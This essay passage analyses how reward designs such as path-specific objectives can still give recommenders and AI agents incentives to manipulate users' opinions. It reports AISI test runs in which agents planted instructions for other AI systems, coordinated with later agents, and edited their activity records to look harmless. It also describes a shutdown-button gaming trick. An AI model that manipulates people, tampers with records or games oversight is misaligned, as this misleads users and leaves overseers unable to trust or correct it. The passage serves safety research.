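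People also have memories, so an assistant can influence later sessions without storing anything. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study that randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Although the chatbots retained nothing between conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Their preference for seeking advice from friends and family over the chatbot was also weaker, by 0.37 points.

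The effect is small, but it suggests a path from flattery to what people expect from others, and then to how often they later return to the chatbot. Deleting the assistant's memory wouldn't remove that path. The hospital experiment offers a further hint, because visits by patients who had been given access to the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a diagnostic test three to six months after the links had expired. Chen and colleagues treat this as suggestive because it was only marginally significant and the effect on prescriptions had faded.

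### Other users and shared social effects

If an agent's reward adds up clicks from many users, it can benefit from what they do to one another:

$$\text{action} \to \text{Ann shares a post} \to \text{Ben's opinion} \to \text{Ben's clicks} \to \text{total reward}$$

Protecting Ann's opinions does not block this route, since she can share a post without changing her mind. Protecting everyone's opinions would block it if the designer computes all the baselines together. A designer who draws a separate graph for each user leaves out the arrow from Ann to Ben. If the agent's score for its actions towards Ann includes only her own clicks, the route matters only when Ben's response in turn affects her.

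One reason to draw separate graphs is that the usual experiments assume no interference, meaning that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) discusses this assumption. The assumption can fail when an AI system learns from its conversations, or when a human conversation partner carries emotions from one conversation into another.

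A simple model shows what such experiments miss. Let $T_i$ be 1 if user $i$ gets a new recommender and 0 otherwise, and let $F_i$ be the share of that user's friends who get it. Suppose the change in the user's daily clicks is

$$Y_i = \beta T_i + \gamma F_i.$$

If a company randomly assigns the new recommender to individual users, users with and without it have, on average, the same share of friends who have it, so the difference in clicks between the groups is $\beta$. Giving the recommender to everyone changes clicks by $\beta + \gamma$. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.03$, the experiment would detect less than half of the total effect, while an agent trained on total clicks would be rewarded for all of it.

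*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments in which individuals give up social media. Someone who quits may still have friends who show them posts or browse in their company. The experiment would then underestimate the effect of everyone quitting.

Experiments have begun to measure effects between users. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), a language-model bot joined networks of people who could choose whom to follow. Participants tended to follow the bot and other people whose views were closer to the bot's, so the bot affected which human opinions they heard. In this case it steered them towards more accurate views, but a bot could steer people towards inaccurate views in the same way.

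The hospital experiment tested for spillover and found none. Chen and colleagues assigned 117 physicians to a group in which some patients had chatbot access and 62 to a group in which none did. Patients without access received similar care in both groups, so physicians apparently did not apply what they heard from chatbot users to other patients. But patients had used the chatbot before only about 9% of the online-booked visits to physicians in the first group, and the experiment lasted a month, so the result may not hold when most patients arrive with advice from an AI system.

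Effects could also spread if people spend less time with one another. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week study of 981 people, found that those who used a chatbot more each day socialised less. The study randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, so the link may exist because lonelier people used the chatbot more. Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect of sycophancy on time spent with others.

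Effects on the friends have mostly been studied in simulation. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) simulated students who could confide in each other or in an AI system. They confided in friends 16.7 times per 100 student-days without the AI system and 8.9 times with an affirming one. The students were software agents, so the result shows how such an effect could work but not whether it happens in real classrooms.

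### Other AI systems that talk to people

An agent may reach a person by influencing another AI system:

$$\text{action} \to \text{text another system reads} \to \text{that system's output} \to \text{person} \to \text{reward}$$

The designer may see the other system as ordinary software and so assume it belongs in the robust state, or may not know it is there. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) studies platforms where AI bots pass as human users and the researcher can't tell which accounts are bots.

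A path-specific objective doesn't automatically account for other agents, so the designer has to model how every other system responds. The agent still has an incentive to influence people through those systems if the designer has not protected those people's opinions.

The AISI runs provide direct evidence for the first arrow. An agent tried to plant instructions where it reasoned that other automated AI systems might find and follow them. In another case, an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. AISI had set up the runs as separate tests, but a public website connected them.

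So far, researchers have mainly argued for and simulated the complete route, in which one AI system influences another, which then changes a person's mind. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* simulates a dating forum with 200 users, half of them bots that post cynical complaints. Threads that attract replies become more visible and so attract more replies, which lets bots and simulated humans influence each other. This feedback is built into the simulation, so the results can't be used to estimate how strong the effect is on a real platform.

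### Records and measurements people rely on

People often judge an agent by records of what it did, such as logs, reports and performance scores. If the agent can change a record, it can change what people believe and what they then allow:

$$\text{action} \to \text{record} \to \text{person's belief about events} \to \text{person's decision} \to \text{reward}$$

Designers can easily omit this route because they usually treat records as a view of the system rather than as part of it. Farquhar and colleagues give a related example of a delicate state, a measure of the agent's performance that another agent uses. The same reasoning applies when a person uses the measure, but the designer has to recognise that the agent can affect it.

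In the AISI case, other people publicly challenged the agent's proposed code change, and the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also considered continuing under a new identity. This is direct evidence that an agent will alter a record that people use to make a decision, though it comes from one line of activity in one test, and the attempt failed.

A model's written reasoning is another such record, since overseers may read it to understand why the model acted. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that invalid justifications like those of Mythos 5 could make monitoring harder. They do not show that the model wrote the justifications to mislead anyone, but even without that intent, the route exists if the reasoning affects an overseer's judgement and that judgement affects the reward.

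Records can also be spoken, such as a patient's account of their symptoms. In the hospital experiment, visits lasted about nine minutes, so physicians depended heavily on these accounts. Among physicians who had some patients with chatbot access, 24.8% reported that patients described their symptoms very clearly, compared with 19.4% of the other physicians. The difference suggests that an assistant can change the information an expert works from without communicating with the expert, though the estimate is imprecise because only 171 physicians answered the survey. Clearer descriptions may well be an improvement.

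Records such as surveys and click logs also supply the baseline for a path-specific objective, and records that the agent cannot write to are safer. AISI discovered the July incident through such a record, when its general network monitoring flagged unusual data transfers out of one of its systems.

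## Dependencies that training adds and the graph does not show

The arrows in a causal influence diagram describe what happens while a system runs but leave out how its functions were produced. A designer may write a reward function by hand or fit it to data about how people behave. If people had behaved differently, the fitted function would be different, and an agent trained on it might learn a different policy. So a designer can draw every route from the agent's action to a person and still miss a way that people's susceptibility to influence shapes what the agent does.

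### Mechanised causal graphs

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) adds these dependencies to the graph. Its mechanised causal graph gives each variable a second node, called a mechanism, for the rule that produces the variable's value from its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. The mechanism of a user's opinion is how that opinion responds to posts. If $\tilde W$ and $\tilde V$ are the mechanisms of $W$ and $V$, an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ means that changing the rule for $W$ and retraining the system would change the rule for $V$.

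Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse decides ($D$) to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor. Its position $X$ matches its choice with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. Utility $U$ is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, so the ordinary graph is $D \to X \to U$. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

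$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

If the mouse tries to go left, the probability is 0.3, so after many trials it learns to go right. If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn again, the two probabilities swap and the mouse learns to go left. Changing the rule for $U$ has changed the rule for $D$, so the mechanised graph has an arrow $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it chose would also reverse its policy, which gives a second arrow, $\tilde X \to \tilde D$.

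The change must last for many trials. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse still goes right. A one-off change to a variable's value therefore reveals nothing about arrows between mechanisms.

To find the arrows, the discovery algorithm takes each pair of nodes, holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second responds. It then tests why each response between mechanisms occurs. If the experimenter makes the reward independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice, so the ice mattered only because of the cheese. The response to the cheese's location survives this kind of test because nothing lies downstream of $U$, but it disappears if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow with both properties terminal. The algorithm labels a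 variable a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow and a utility if its mechanism sends one, so it can identify the mouse's choice and goal without being given those labels.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Often the process that created the system adapts, rather than the system itself. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would go on switching it as before, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Similarly, a trained policy with frozen weights doesn't adapt, though retraining would produce a new one. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy.

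Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm recovers the correct graph, but only under demanding assumptions. The experimenter must be able to replace the rule for any variable with any deterministic function, and every agent must respond optimally to each replacement. An experimenter can replace rules this way in a simulator, but cannot do the same to how real people form opinions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) calls the algorithm theoretical rather than practical. It also objects that they never define what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent in only one version.

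A designer can still use the idea as a thought experiment, which Kenton and colleagues also recommend. The designer imagines that people reacted differently to the same content and that everything that learns from data was refit and retrained, then asks which other rules would change.

### A recommender trained on predicted clicks

Kenton and colleagues apply this to the recommender from *Agent Incentives* that is rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. In its graph, $M$ is the model of the user's original opinions, $D$ is the choice of posts and $U$ is the number of clicks $M$ predicts. An arrow runs from $D$ to the influenced opinions $H_2$, but none runs from $H_2$ to $U$, so by the graphical test, the recommender has no instrumental control incentive over $H_2$.

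The mechanised graph depends on how the designer obtained the click predictions. If the designer fitted the model to past clicks, as is common in practice, the data already contain people's reactions to earlier content. Had people reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks and training would produce a different policy:

$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D.$$

For example, suppose a week of persuasive posts soon changes a user's opinion, and the changed opinion raises clicks from 0.2 to 0.5 per post. A week of plain posts leaves both the opinion and the click rate unchanged. A model fitted to weekly averages, with the original opinion and the type of post as inputs, predicts 0.5 for persuasive posts and 0.2 for plain ones, so the recommender learns to show persuasive posts. Suppose a different population resents persuasion and clicks only 0.1 times per post after a persuasive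 week. The refitted model then predicts 0.1 for persuasive posts, and the retrained recommender shows plain ones.

In the anxiety example, the direct arrow from posts to clicks included the effect of a missing variable. Here the designer has included the changed opinions in the graph and correctly left out an arrow from them to the reward, but the fitted function still includes their effect.

The incentive proof remains true because it holds the functions fixed. Once the click model exists, changing a real user's opinions does not affect the recommender's reward. The thought experiment changes how people respond to posts and repeats the training, which shows that the recommender's policy does depend on how it can influence people. Kenton and colleagues interpret this dependence as goal-directed influence. On either description, the recommender in the example shows persuasive posts because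 they changed people's minds in the past.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when the mechanisms of all non-decision variables have no incoming arrows. They say this assumption is often reasonable, since researchers commonly treat mechanisms as independent. But they also say their example calls some applications into question, including path-specific objectives. They leave extending the analysis to interdependent mechanisms for future work.

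The original design is still valid under another reading, which Kenton and colleagues think was probably intended. Farquhar and colleagues describe the preference model as frozen, and treat this as equivalent to holding the delicate state at its starting value. If the model predicts the clicks of someone whose opinions stay at that value, changing how opinions respond to posts doesn't change the predictions, so there is no arrow from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde U$. The ordinary graph is the same under both readings.

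Which reading applies depends on whether the training data let the model separate a post's appeal from the effect of the opinions it produces. Freezing the model does not settle this, because freezing only stops later data from changing the predictions. In the numerical example, the designer could freeze the model before the recommender ran, and it would still predict 0.5 clicks for persuasive posts.

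Recent industry research suggests that ordinary logs are a poor source for this. Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* that the deployed policy, users' past behaviour and the platform's filtering all confound the interaction logs on which recommenders learn, so the training data are partly a product of the system that the designer is trying to optimise. They developed a training method to cope with this and evaluated it on millions of Spotify users. They aim for better prediction when conditions change and don't claim to identify all the hidden causes in the logs, so a model could meet that goal and still give posts credit for changing tastes.

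Kenton and colleagues' condition is also stricter than necessary. To compute a path-specific objective with a policy baseline, the designer simulates how opinions would develop under a trusted default policy. If people reacted differently to the default posts, the simulated opinions would change, and so would the scores and possibly the trained policy. The path from $\tilde H_2$ to $\tilde D$ therefore exists even when the designer computes the objective correctly and the agent gains nothing by changing anyone's opinions.

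The two cases differ in a narrower version of the thought experiment, which changes only people's reactions to posts other than the default ones. The scores stay the same under the path-specific objective, because the designer holds opinions at values that depend only on the default, but the scores change with the model fitted to past clicks. An incoming arrow is therefore a reason to check what a fitted function has learned, but it doesn't by itself show that the objective rewards manipulation.

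### The actor and the critic

Dependencies between mechanisms can also mislead a designer who treats one part of a training system as the whole agent. In many reinforcement learning systems, two parts learn together: a critic that estimates how much reward each possible action would bring, and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions.

Kenton and colleagues model a single step of this process. The critic outputs $Q$, a list with one estimate for each action. The actor chooses $A$, which affects the state $S$, which in turn determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it chose, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is higher the closer that estimate is to the real reward:

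$$W = -(R - Y)^2.$$

An actor-critic system as a whole learns to choose actions that lead to states with high reward, which is what people ordinarily mean by trying to influence the state and the reward. A causal graph can miss this if it treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mechanical part that carries out the critic's advice, which seems a natural way to model the system. In that graph, neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's output to its utility, so the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive over either. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano with raising this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

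The mechanised graph locates the mistake. If the state responded to actions in a different way, the critic would learn different estimates, and the actor would then learn a different policy:

$$\tilde S \to \tilde Q \to \tilde A.$$

The critic-only graph treats the actor's rule as independent of the critic's. The discovery algorithm instead finds two decisions with two utilities. A designer can't apply the test for instrumental control incentives to this graph because the test covers only one agent. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need to develop a version for several agents. Until then, a designer can use a coarser graph that merges actor and critic into one agent whose action affects the state and whose utility is the reward. That graph does show an incentive to control the state and the reward.

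If the state includes a user's opinions, a system that learns to change them would look harmless in the critic-only graph, because the critic's only goal is accurate prediction and its utility does not favour one opinion over another. A designer who checks each component of a training system separately could therefore approve them all and miss what they do together.

Kenton and colleagues describe another case that their own algorithm gets wrong. One agent's choice $A$ affects only a second agent's utility, and the second agent's choice $B$ affects the first agent's utility $U^A$. No path runs from the choice $A$ to $U^A$. But the second agent learns to respond to the first agent's policy, which gives the route

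$$\tilde A \to \tilde B \to B \to U^A.$$

Something similar could happen between a recommender and the publishers whose articles it ranks. A single recommendation doesn't affect what publishers write, but if the recommender regularly promotes alarming headlines, publishers may learn to write more of them, and readers may come to click on little else. The recommender's policy then changes readers even though no single decision does. The algorithm assumes that agents don't exploit such routes, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to. The answer depends heavily on whether a training method rewards an action only for its own consequences or rewards a whole policy for the consequences of having that policy.

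### Hidden incentives and outer loops

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, had already shown experimentally that changing the training method can have this effect. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, as when a recommender makes its users easier to predict. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. Training reveals the incentive if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and experience, and a present incentive that is not revealed is hidden. A causal influence diagram can show only which incentives may be present.

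A common way to hide an incentive is to make the learner myopic, so that it maximises only the reward for the current step. Changing people's tastes increases reward at later steps, so a myopic learner should have no reason to do it. Krueger and colleagues built two very small environments, which they call unit tests, to check whether a training method really keeps the incentive hidden.

In one test, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that action and the previous one.

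| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the reward at the current step by 1/2 and reduces the reward at the next step by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect every time and earn −1/2 per step, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0. Cooperation is the failure here, because it shows that the agent has learned to give up present reward to improve its future situation.

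The other test is a simple model of a recommender that makes its users more predictable. The learner predicts two random targets, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other has no variance at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. The learner fails to the extent that it makes a worse prediction now to get an easier task later.

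Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In the prisoner's dilemma, it ranked learners by their reward at the last step of each interval. Each learner was still myopic and the reward function was unchanged, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed. Among populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the prisoner's dilemma, larger ones failed more often because they are more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate and does unusually well.

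They propose two explanations. The first is that selection works on a longer time scale than the learning within each interval, so it rewards effects that individual learners ignore. To test this, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximises total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, as the explanation predicts.

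Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of a single step. The second explanation is that a learner's current action is evidence of its previous one. A learner that is cooperating now has probably been cooperating for some time and earns 0, while an established defector earns −1/2. Selecting on the latest reward alone therefore tends to favour cooperators.

This second effect can occur without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with no weight on future reward and a random action 10% of the time. Ten of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time. Because an agent usually repeated its last action, its estimate for defecting came mostly from steps where it had also defected on the previous step. The result needed a favourable start, with one artificial memory of defecting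 with a bad outcome and a first step that followed cooperation. Without these, the agents always learned to defect.

The environments are tiny, and the policy in the prisoner's dilemma has a single adjustable parameter, so the failure rates can't be extrapolated to large systems. The tests do show that myopic learning inside a system doesn't make the whole system myopic. Krueger and colleagues reduced the failures by moving learners between copies of the environment at every step. They also warn more generally that relying on the training method to hide an incentive is fragile if developers don't know they are doing so.

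A path-specific objective can have the same problem if the outer loop uses a different score. Farquhar and colleagues also used population-based training in their recommender simulation, and they included the path-specific objective in the score they used to choose which learners to copy. If they had applied the objective only to each learner's own training and selected on real clicks, selection would have favoured learners whose influence on users' tastes happened to bring more clicks.

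### Selection and retraining in current systems

Researchers are still developing population-based training, which dates from 2017. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses it mathematically as two processes on different time scales, with gradient learning in an inner loop and selection in an outer loop. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to the later stages of training a language model. In one run, the learning rate, the number of attempts per task and the type of loss function all varied across the population. The best final model came from a lineage that had moved repeatedly between quite different training regimes.

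That work concerns training efficiency and does not test for influence on people. A population trained on separate tasks has little opportunity to reproduce the unit-test result, because one attempt does not change the next task. The risk would arise if developers ranked the models by ratings or clicks from people who had used them for some time.

Developers can create an outer loop without any special algorithm, simply by training several models and keeping the one that does best with real users. Let $u_i$ be the clicks that recommender $i$ gets at users' baseline opinions, and $b_i$ the further clicks it gets because it has changed those opinions as a side effect. The developer observes $u_i + b_i$. Suppose the two parts vary independently and normally across recommenders, with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_b$, and $b_i$ averages zero. If the developer keeps the best of 20,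 the winner's expected gain from changed opinions is about

$$1.87 \times \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_b^2}},$$

where 1.87 is the expected maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. With both standard deviations at 0.01 clicks per post, the gain is about 0.013. None of the 20 recommenders had an incentive to change opinions, but the developer has selected for doing so. Choosing by $u_i$ alone would bring the expected gain back to zero. A live test, though, measures the sum, and separating the parts requires the causal model that the developer was unsure of in the first place.

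Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends this reasoning to AI systems in general. It predicts that a system will have the motivations and other cognitive patterns that lead it to act in ways that get those patterns selected. To estimate how strongly selection favours a pattern, one works out which actions the pattern would lead to and how much those actions would help the pattern gain influence in deployment. The follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that this influence is itself a possible consequence of the system's actions and belongs in the graph with the other consequences. If a person's favourable opinion of a model makes developers more likely to deploy it, the graph needs a path from the model's actions through that opinion to its deployment, even if no reward function mentions the opinion.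 The argument is theoretical, and Redwood Research notes that its graph leaves out important mechanisms.

Many recommenders also keep learning after release, so selection has no single end point. A reply in the comments on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests asking what gives a pattern influence at a particular time during deployment. The designer's graph would need a new set of mechanisms for each round of retraining.

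*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes one such round, in which a video platform temporarily promoted reminder videos to some users late at night. Users' responses could enter the recommender's training data and so affect what it showed them after the campaign ended. According to the paper's model, the effect persists only if the platform uses those responses in its next update. The effect should be larger for users whose preferences the recommender had estimated with less certainty, and small signals may have no effect if the platform retrains only when the data pass some threshold.

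Retraining of this kind carries past influence forward but doesn't necessarily reward it. If each version of a recommender is trained only to predict the next click, its training doesn't reward it for how the posts it shows will affect the data used to train its successor. But once the platform also chooses between versions by how their users behave months later, it builds successors from the versions that influenced their users most profitably.

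## Proxies that carry the protected state's influence

Scoring an action with a path-specific objective requires predicting what would happen if the action changed everything it normally changes except the delicate state. Suppose the delicate state is a person's opinions. An action that changes them usually changes other things about the person too, such as what they know. Their knowledge is then a proxy for their opinions, because it carries information about them. If the predictive model attributes the effects of the opinions to the knowledge, the agent is again rewarded for manipulation, which can happen even when the designer's graph is complete and correct.

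### The sword and the mace

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) demonstrates this with the mobile game described earlier, in which an agent chooses a new player's opponent in order to sell items. Let $R$ be the player's ranking of the items and $K$ their knowledge of how to play. The designer protects $R$, so the agent scores each opponent by what the player would buy if $R$ kept its original value and $K$ changed as it really does.

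In the first version of the example, the player can buy a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that works no better. The agent can choose a strong opponent who carries either one. Both opponents teach the player that swords are useful, so $K$ is the same, but only the opponent with the flashy sword makes the player overrate that sword. With $R$ held at its original value, the model predicts that the player will buy the longsword whichever opponent they meet, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword, as the designer intended.

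Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. The mace is also no better than the longsword, but players use it differently. A player who loses to it starts learning to fight with a mace and starts to overrate maces, so $K$ and $R$ change together. The table adds invented prices of 2 for the longsword and 10 for the mace.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Spending |
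|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | sword skills | unchanged | 2 |
| Mace | mace skills | overrates the mace | 10 |
| Mace | mace skills | unchanged | never observed |

The agent needs the last row to score the mace opponent. A model that attributes the extra spending to the ranking predicts 2 for that row, and a model that attributes it to knowledge predicts 10. Both fit every observed purchase perfectly. With the second model, the agent sends new players to opponents with maces, as it would with no protection.

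A model could also divide the extra 8 between the two causes. If it attributes a share $k$ to knowledge, the mace opponent scores $2 + 8k$ and the longsword opponent scores 2, so the agent chooses the mace for any $k$ above zero. At $k = 0$ the two opponents tie, so the agent might still choose the mace. Armstrong and Gorman note that such methods often leave a bad policy available and remove only part of the incentive to choose it.

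The click logs in the anxiety example left a similar ambiguity between users' opinions and the post itself. Adding a variable to the graph can't resolve the ambiguity here, because $K$ is already in the graph, so the designer needs different data. For example, a practice mode that taught players to use a mace without showing the mace winning might produce some players who have mace skills but keep their original ranking.

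An agent can sometimes learn from observation how people behave before it has influenced them. Holtman, commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's post, imagines an agent that chooses a sequence of five posts, which ends when the user doesn't follow a link. Users follow each link to a cat post 50% of the time. They follow the first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but reading that post changes their opinion of pandas, and they follow every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore bring $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ clicks on average, while five cat posts bring about 0.97. If the agent has to assume that the user's opinion never changes, every panda link has a 40% chance, the panda sequence falls to about 0.66 clicks, and the agent shows cats. The agent can learn the 40% figure by observation because everyone who sees a first panda link still has their original opinion. In the mace example, the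 ranking and the knowledge change in the same match, so the agent can't observe one changing before the other.

### The argument from mutual information

Armstrong and Gorman think the problem is general. Suppose the agent at first has no data on $R$. Manipulative matches raise spending through $R$ and also tend to produce particular values of $K$, so the agent learns that those values of $K$ go with high spending. In some set-ups, later giving the agent data on $R$ and holding $R$ at its original value when scoring removes the correlation between manipulative matches and high predicted spending. Armstrong and Gorman see no reason to expect that in general, although the correlation may weaken. They add that a learned model will tend to favour the actions that were best before the designer introduced the protection.

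This argument describes what usually happens, and mutual information alone is not enough to cause the failure. Suppose that rankings also vary for reasons unrelated to the match, that the designer measures them exactly, and that there are many players with every combination of ranking and knowledge. If knowledge has no effect of its own on spending, it will not improve a well-fitted model's predictions of spending once the ranking is known. The failure also requires something else, such as missing combinations or noisy measurement of the protected variable.

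One way to avoid proxies is to protect a variable that nothing in the present predicts. An earlier proposal by Armstrong used a random future event, which had no mutual information with anything the agent could affect or observe when it acted. But opinions have many proxies, since almost everything a person reads, says or buys carries some information about that person's opinions.

### Side effect or target

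Everitt replied that he and his colleagues agreed with part of the post. They accepted that a variable is not safe just because the agent has no control incentive over it. The agent may still influence the variable as a side effect of pursuing its real objective, especially when the variable and utility are statistically dependent. He said that the concept of a control incentive captures the agent's instrumental goals, and that they had renamed it "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it more clearly from side effects.

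Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than that. He wrote that when there is mutual information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the protected variable, so the method doesn't seem to do what its designers intended. Everitt accepted that there might be subtleties.

Everitt is right about the definition. Under the model that credits knowledge, the predicted spending does not depend on $R$, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over $R$. But as long as the same matches change both variables, this agent makes the same matches as one that is trying to change rankings, and the player is no better off. The two agents would differ if they could also show an advertisement that made players overrate the mace without teaching them anything. Only the unprotected agent would have a reason to show it.

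Farquhar and colleagues relate Armstrong and Gorman's problem to the stability of the delicate state. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but concede that stability is a matter of degree and seems hard to prove.

The mace example puts more strain on the delicate state than random influence would. The agent selects matches by a score that still includes the profit from changed rankings, through a proxy, so it will tend to find the matches that change rankings most profitably. This steady pressure in one direction might change a belief that would withstand random influences in many directions.

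### Learning from improbable cases

With enough data, there may be a few players who have mace skills and their original ranking, but they are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose opponents for every player based on data from this artist.

Suppose 1% of the players who meet the mace keep their original ranking, and 90% of these buy the mace because they like how it looks, while the rest buy the longsword. Their average spending is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$. An agent that scores the mace opponent by looking up players with mace skills and an unchanged ranking will use 9.2 as its spending estimate for every player, compared with 2 for the longsword opponent.

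Selecting players whose rankings happened not to change is a mistake, because the objective requires predicting what ordinary players would do if their rankings had not changed. The two methods give the same answer only if whatever makes a player's ranking resistant to change has no separate effect on what they buy. This problem arises even in a single match. Over several steps, there is the further problem that experiments cannot identify path-specific effects.

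An agent might also exploit the same confusion between selecting and intervening. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes scoring an agent as though some variable, such as whether someone presses a shutdown button, had a fixed probability unaffected by its actions. A later comment on the note describes an agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed if the ticket loses. Whenever nobody presses the button, then, the ticket has won. If the formula gives an unpressed button a fixed probability of one half, the agent scores itself as though it won the lottery half the time.

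Farquhar and colleagues' formula avoids this fault when the designer computes it from a correct causal model. Holding the button unpressed doesn't change the lottery draw, because the draw happens before the button press. A score estimated from past records in which the button wasn't pressed would have the fault.

### Measurement error in the protected state

A designer who has data on every combination still has to measure the delicate state. Researchers in psychology and epidemiology face the same problem in mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and a direct effect that does not. If the delicate state is the mediator, a path-specific objective rewards the direct effect.

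*Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, notes that measurement error in the mediator has received much less discussion than confounding. VanderWeele, Valeri and Ogburn (2012) made the same point years earlier in *The role of measurement error and misclassification in mediation analysis*.

The effect on an agent's score follows from a simple linear model. Let $A$ be 1 for a manipulative action and 0 for the default, and suppose that

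$$Z = \alpha A + \varepsilon_Z, \qquad U = \tau A + \beta Z + \varepsilon_U.$$

The action shifts the opinion $Z$ by $\alpha$, each unit of $Z$ adds $\beta$ to utility, and the action's remaining effect on utility is $\tau$. If the designer could hold the true $Z$ at its baseline, the action would score $\tau$ more than the default.

The designer sees only a measurement $Z^* = Z + e$, where $e$ is random error unrelated to the action, the opinion or the utility. Among people who received the same action, some of the variation in $Z^*$ reflects real differences of opinion and the rest is error. The reliability $\lambda$ is the real share:

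$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_Z) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

The best linear estimate of someone's true opinion starts from the average for the action they received, $\alpha A$, and moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards their measurement:

$$\hat Z = \alpha A + \lambda(Z^* - \alpha A) = \alpha(1-\lambda)A + \lambda Z^*.$$

Substituting this into the equation for utility gives the model that a linear fit would find:

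$$\hat U = [\tau + \alpha\beta(1-\lambda)]\,A + \beta\lambda Z^*.$$

When the designer holds $Z^*$ at its baseline, the action scores $\tau + \alpha\beta(1-\lambda)$ relative to the default. The protection therefore removes only a fraction $\lambda$ of the reward for changing the opinion. Valeri (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Causal Mediation Analysis*, derives the same term, $\alpha\beta(1-\lambda)$, as the bias in the estimated direct effect of a treatment.

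Take $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\tau = -0.1$, so that the action is worth taking only because it changes opinions.

| Reliability $\lambda$ | Score of the manipulative action | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | default |
| 0.9 | −0.05 | default |
| 0.8 | 0 | tie |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | manipulative action |
| 0 | +0.40 | manipulative action |

When reliability is zero, the score is the same as under the ordinary objective. The error is systematic, because whenever changing an opinion brings reward, $\alpha\beta$ is positive and the error raises the score of the action that changes the opinion.

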